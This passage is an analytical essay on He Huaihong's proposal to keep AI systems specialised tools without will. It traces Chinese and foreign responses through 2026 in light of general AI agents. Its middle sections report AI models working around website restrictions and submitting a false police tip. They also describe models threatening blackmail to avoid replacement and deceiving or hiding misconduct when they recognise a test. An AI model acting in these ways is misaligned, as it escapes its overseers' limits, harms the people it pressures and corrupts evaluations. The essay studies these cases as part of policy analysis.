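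They also use terms differently. Han treats artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as the same thing, a machine that sets its own goals and can do any intellectual work a human can. Han even avoids the usual Chinese translation of "general", 通用, because it has a strongly passive sense, like something for general use. By this definition, a general machine that stays a tool is a contradiction, and He Huaihong's two limits become one. The definition simplifies Han's proposal, but it leaves out the question-answering system, which is general and has no goals of its own.

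Han took the prospect of such machines seriously, but Chen was more doubtful. Chen was a roboticist who also headed the AI ethics committee that the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence set up in 2019. In an article that December, which Hou summarises, he said that AI experts had not predicted a future in which AI rules humanity, and that no solid evidence showed it must happen. He did not expect it in the short term, and thought people should face the longer-term risk through scientific research rather than subjective conjecture. On present harms, such as violations of privacy, he argued that every new industry causes problems that only its further development can solve, so slowing it down delays the solutions.

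The appeal to experts was too sweeping, since Gu Xianfeng, a computer scientist, had warned in 2016 that humans would lose the lead. But the demand for evidence applies to the weakest part of He Huaihong's argument, its prediction about technology. His best reply is that Chen's method works for faults people can correct after they appear, as they did with unsafe cars and boilers, but proof that a machine was beyond correction might come only after someone had built it. The same reasoning could justify banning almost any new technology, so He Huaihong still needs evidence that superintelligence is a likely enough danger to deserve an exception. The kind of research Chen wanted would help him provide it.

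Wang Tian'en's doubts about value loading support He Huaihong's argument, but they led Wang to suggest that a future superintelligence could help people solve the problem. People would then have to trust the machine's advice on values before knowing whether its own values were sound, which is the risk He Huaihong wants to avoid.

### How far the argument reached

In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Song explains why philosophers in China have panicked less about AI than those in the West. Song directs the China Center and edited both volumes. She points out that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not place humans at the top of the universe. Daoism has always had immortals, so a digital being could be one more kind of super-being. The ancient *Book of Changes* teaches that everything constantly changes, which makes uncertainty easier to accept. She adds that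 many Chinese philosophers do not believe machines will become more intelligent than people.

He Huaihong is less of an exception among Chinese philosophers than he first appears. Zhao was alarmed too. According to Song, many philosophers in China want AI to be guided, and sometimes suppressed, out of respect for natural ways of life. She also reports a widespread view that humans may themselves be the main problem and must look inward first, which is close to He Huaihong's premise about self-control. Not all Confucians welcomed machines as companions. At a debate in the winter of 2018 on whether the old distinction between humans and beasts applies to robots, Dong Ping argued that AI should develop only in the service of human dignity and human purposes. Dai Maotang and Zuo Hui denied that robots have free will. These philosophers would also keep AI a tool, though partly because they think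 it cannot be anything else. He Huaihong differs from them in believing that it could, and in wanting to prohibit this.

Song knows the philosophers well, but her explanation is an interpretation, and she does not survey their opinions. It is also weaker evidence about China than about the Chinese classics, since she says that a human-centred outlook is still prevalent in the industrialising country.

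The surveys of the literature suggest that He Huaihong had little influence. Hou, who covers work from July 2017 to January 2021, does not mention him. Hou was selecting notable topics and did not aim at completeness, so the omission is weak evidence, though slightly stronger because he included Du Yanyong's call for limits, which predates that period. Xie Hongming, Chen Liang and Yang Yingnan (2019), in *如何认识人工智能的伦理冲突*, review 298 Chinese and international publications from 1997 to 2018. They do not discuss He Huaihong either, although they cite Zhao and a Li Lun article published in *探索与争鸣* in 2018, the same journal and year as He Huaihong's two essays. However, they submitted their review in January 2019, when those essays were still new.

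Zhao's essay clearly circulated more widely than He Huaihong's argument. Ding devoted a whole issue of his newsletter on Chinese AI policy to a translation of it. He Huaihong's fellowship and chapter show that a well-connected institute valued his views, but not that other philosophers took up his argument.

He Huaihong's conclusion appeared more often than his name did. Xie Hongming and his colleagues divide opinion on AI into three camps, and they list Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk in the cautious camp, but no Chinese philosophers. Yet they conclude by recommending vigorous development of weak (specialised) AI and restrictions on strong AI.

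## The proposal in an age of general AI agents, 2023 to 2026

Nearly all machines were already specialised when He Huaihong proposed in 2018 to keep them that way. That changed after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions on almost any subject. A single model of this kind can now write software, translate a contract and discuss a patient's symptoms. Many such models also work as agents, planning and carrying out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. In an interview in People's Daily (2026), the academic Zhu Konglin says that models and agents now draft plans, make first medical assessments, take part in company decisions and operate equipment. His students use them for research, and old people use them for companionship. All of this goes beyond the limit on general capability that He Huaihong proposed.

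His own view of the change is unclear. His 2021 essay on technology and the humanities came out almost two years before ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether he has since kept, changed or dropped his limits. But it contains a principle he could apply to general machines. He argues that human nature leaves room for improvement but also limits how much people can expect of themselves, and he suggests that they accept a basic universal morality to restrain their conduct. By this reasoning, he would not give up a rule merely because people had broken it, but he would have to consider whether they are able to keep it. A ban on general machines would be much harder to keep now than in 2018 because so many people rely on them.

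General systems have not so far permanently escaped human control, so generality alone does not cause the disaster he feared, at least at the present level of ability. His argument never required that it would. The limit on generality was valuable mainly as a safety margin against a will that might arise unplanned, and people have now used up much of that margin without learning at what level of ability the danger begins. The benefits people would give up under his proposal have also become clearer. In 2018 nobody could say what general systems would be good for, so it was easy to suppose that specialised tools would provide most of AI's benefits. Today a shopkeeper can use one general system for accounts, letters and a website.

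### An agent that worked around restrictions

In October 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use". During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent false information to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, an incident covered in Fortune's "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip..." (October 2026). Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

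Claude went past the restrictions while working on tasks that people had given it. By He Huaihong's definition, it seems to have pursued those people's goals badly, by misjudging what they permitted, rather than shown an autonomous will.

The comparison makes the machine's behaviour look slightly more innocent than it is, though. A gate may be locked by accident, but a restriction often reflects what the people in charge want. An agent that can recognise this and still carries on is putting its task above their wishes, and a more capable agent might do the same when they try to switch it off. Anthropic could still take the internet access away, which matters under the narrower definition, by which a machine has a will if it resists correction. He Huaihong would probably not count the case as will, but he would still have good reason to worry about it.

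His other limits fit the case better than the limit on will, which sounds the most relevant but would not have prevented the incident. The limit on generality would have prevented it, because a program that only reads X-rays cannot fill in a form on a police website. Anthropic's remedy also resembles his demand that machines stay small, if "small" refers to a machine's reach.

Some laboratory experiments show behaviour closer to that of something with a will. In the Chinese text of his 2026 interview, on 环球网, Zeng Yi cites findings that leading language models deceive people to protect themselves when they face replacement, and conceal misconduct when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment of the first kind, in which models managed a fictional company's email and could discover that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair.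 Many threatened to expose the affair. Some did so even when the replacement would have pursued the same goal, so the threat is hard to explain as a means to that goal.

He Huaihong could reasonably call this a rudimentary will. However, the researchers had arranged the scene so that blackmail was almost the only way out, and a model trained on human writing may only be continuing the story the way such stories usually go. That explanation would leave the executive no better off. It matters more to the designers, who had not given these models a wish to survive and would have believed they were obeying a rule against autonomous will.

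### Chinese positions since ChatGPT

Zeng shares much of He Huaihong's fear but would set the limit on AI higher. In 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, calling for a pause of at least six months in developing systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. He told Shen (2023), a reporter for *Wenhui Daily*, that large models could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks, and that few of the companies building them said how they would prevent it. Zeng doubted that six months would be long enough, but thought any preparation was better than none.

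By 2026 Zeng accepted general AI as a tool and was alarmed only by superintelligence. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) he asks developers to slow down and to keep safety guardrails in place even where they reduce a model's abilities. His long-term remedy is nearly the opposite of He Huaihong's. Ideally, he says, a superintelligence would develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself. Developers now train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Zeng expects this method to fail with a superintelligence.

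This goes further than value loading, because the machine would work out its own morality. Zeng wants this because rules imposed from outside may not constrain a mind that surpasses its makers, so such a mind should care about them. He Huaihong could accept that premise and conclude instead that people should not make such a mind. Zeng also warns that even a small departure from human values could be catastrophic in a machine that powerful. If so, letting it find its own values is very risky, and the slow pace Zeng recommends would have to last until somebody knew how to do this safely.

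Yang Qingfeng, the Fudan University philosopher who compares AI's development to fissured rock, places the first break at an earlier stage, a technical break where a tool becomes an agent. He adds a philosophical break, where advanced agents become subjects of knowledge, and an ontological one, which concerns what kind of being they are. He rejects the theory that AI advances step by step from programmable computers through machine learning and deep learning to models that developers have tuned to follow instructions, and remains a tool throughout.

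A distinction between tools and agents fits the slogan "keep AI a tool" better than He Huaihong's own limit on generality does. He could drop his objection to general question-answering systems and draw the line at agents. But developers can easily cross that line. They can turn a question-answering model into an agent by connecting it to a web browser and other software, and feeding the result of each action back to it so that it can choose the next. Extra training makes the model better at this, but the same model can serve as a tool or an agent, so an inspector would have to look at how people use it.

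Other Chinese writers have moved further from the idea of a tool. Sun (2026) proposes governing AI on the basis that humans and AI are two subjects in balance, which develops the kind of view that Peng held in 2020. Researchers at Fudan University proposed in 2026 that people and robots make ethical contracts, under which they would monitor friction, suspend any conflict and leave the decision to human deliberation. He Huaihong's comparison of people with machines suggests the objection that a superintelligence might not share the vulnerability that gives people a reason to keep agreements, so the contracts would work better with less powerful machines, where they are less needed.

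Wang Qian and Zhang Wei (2026), philosophers at Dalian University of Technology, are closer to his restraint. In *从科学文化看人工智能发展的“可能”与“应当”* they argue that people should not do everything technology makes possible, and that human beings must continue to have a use. But they recommend assessment in advance, flexible governance and periodic reconsideration, whereas he would set a fixed prohibition. Their approach would let people change course as evidence came in, but people could also approve a series of small steps towards a machine that nobody would have approved at the start.

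### Human control in official norms

Chinese officials were already calling for controllable AI in the State Council's plan of July 2017, before He Huaihong wrote his essays. In June 2019 a national expert committee issued governance principles for AI that included safety and controllability. In its more specific ethical norms of September 2021, the committee stated that people should be free to refuse an AI service, to leave an interaction with a machine and to halt a system at any time, and that AI must always remain under human control. With its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China also called on other governments to keep AI under human control. In September 2025 the second version of a national AI safety framework added preventing loss of control to its principles. Zhu set a similar red line in People's Daily the following July, that AI must always serve people and never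 dominate them.

These documents sound like He Huaihong, but there is no evidence that he influenced them, and the 2017 wording is a simpler explanation. They also differ from his proposal in substance, since none of them forbids general capability and the government promotes agents. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for new intelligent devices and agents to reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. In official usage, a machine counts as controlled if people can supervise and stop it, however many things it can do. He Huaihong would object that a right to halt a machine matters only while people are able to exercise it. His limits are meant to preserve that ability, while the norms mostly just require that people have it.

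China is also preparing an AI law. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an article in the Hong Kong journal *二十一世紀* (Twenty-First Century), argues that the drafters should not simply work through a list of risks, because this treats AI as uniform and lets anxiety shape the rules. It traces many of the risks to a mismatch between 能, what a system has the power to do, and 智, the intelligence that should accompany that power, and proposes that the law fit both to the task. This would not stop anyone from building a general machine, but if applied strictly, it might keep such a machine out of jobs that a narrower one could do, which is part of what He Huaihong wanted.

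### Three proposals from outside China

The closest counterpart to He Huaihong's proposal is *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre sees the danger in machines that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would prevent that combination and let people develop tools that lack at least one of the three. To make the rule enforceable, he proposes limiting computation to 10^27 elementary operations for training a model and 10^20 per second for running it.

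Aguirre therefore permits the capable question-answering system that He Huaihong forbids, provided it stays under the ceiling and does not act on its own. Aguirre also permits specialised machines with a good deal of independence. But his ceiling would rule out an enormous specialised model, which He Huaihong could exclude only by giving "small" a number. The two also define autonomy differently. Aguirre considers a machine autonomous if it can pursue goals without supervision, wherever the goals come from, so Bostrom's paperclip machine is autonomous by his definition but not by He Huaihong's. Aguirre's account is more coherent because it explains why the three properties are dangerous together. It also leaves less room for error, and the general agents of 2026 already have a good deal of all three.

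In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that has no goals and takes no actions. One part of the system forms theories that could explain the data it receives, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. The system could help researchers and also serve as a guardrail by estimating how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm, so that other software could block the action.

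The Scientist AI is a design rather than a ban, but it excludes more than He Huaihong's rule against autonomous will, because it rules out even goals that people supply. AlphaGo, which plays to win, would not qualify as a Scientist AI, although He Huaihong does not object to it. He Huaihong would forbid the Scientist AI because it can reason about anything. His worry about such systems applies here with some force, because a person could keep asking which action would best achieve some end, carry out each answer, and so supply the missing agency. Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, remarks that many consider the Scientist AI too idealistic. As a guardrail, it is more realistic than He Huaihong's proposal in one way, because it is useful in a world that already has agents.

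The third proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. Congress has not passed it. According to "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI..." in the magazine Reason (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine objects in its headline that the ban would cover existing systems. He Huaihong's proposal would cover them whether or not they had the precursor traits, because it applies to general machines however far they are from superintelligence.

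Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He Huaihong's limits would still allow some of this. A program that only designed better AI models would have one job and no ends of its own, so it would pass both of his main tests. He could forbid people to build the general models it designed, but the designs would already exist. Since he fears the singularity, he has good reason to add a ban on recursive self-improvement to his limits.

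### The objection from competition

The practical objection to all these limits is that autonomy gives companies and armies an advantage. An agent that asks permission at every step saves its user less time than one that finishes the job on its own, so a company that makes its agents ask will lose customers to one that doesn't. Armies have a stronger incentive, because an enemy can jam the radio link to a remote-controlled drone, while a drone that picks its own targets doesn't need the link.

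The record since 2023 supports the objection. Most of the world's leading AI companies carried on through the six months that Zeng and the other signatories wanted them to spend on reflection. Fudan University's report for the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai finds that three years of international calls for tighter regulation had no clear effect, and that competition between models grew fiercer and created new risks. Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk* (2025), a commentary from Beijing, describes the same pattern at conferences, where experts agree on the dangers and sign declarations, and the race resumes when the panels end. This is good evidence that appeals do not work, but weaker evidence about whether binding rules would, because no major power has yet tried a binding limit on autonomy or generality.

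Such rules could change companies' financial incentives. Aguirre proposes strict liability for machines that combine his three properties, so that a victim would not have to prove negligence. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any of the companies responsible. Makers of tools that lack one of the properties would face lighter rules. Insurance would then cost more for makers of independent agents, and a company might find it cheaper to have its agents ask permission. Liability cannot deter a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue, but it could discourage the smaller reckless acts that come before one. It also applies only within a country's borders, and it would do little to restrain a state's own army.

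States need a treaty for that. Zeng points out that this is difficult because one country may be able to create the first superintelligence alone, but making it safe for everybody requires every country's cooperation. The best argument for signing is that a machine its makers cannot control would not benefit them either. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the two leading AI powers can agree on a narrow prohibition of the kind minimal ethics favours. That agreement was easy to reach because it required no inspections and neither side planned to hand over the decision.

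Enforcing a limit on large AI models would require inspectors, who could start by tracking chips. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised processors, which few companies can make and which are hard to hide in such quantities. Tracking chips would become less effective as developers learned to do more with less computation. It would also come too late to enforce He Huaihong's original limit, because developers have already published many general models for anyone to download, and a treaty could not recover all the copies.
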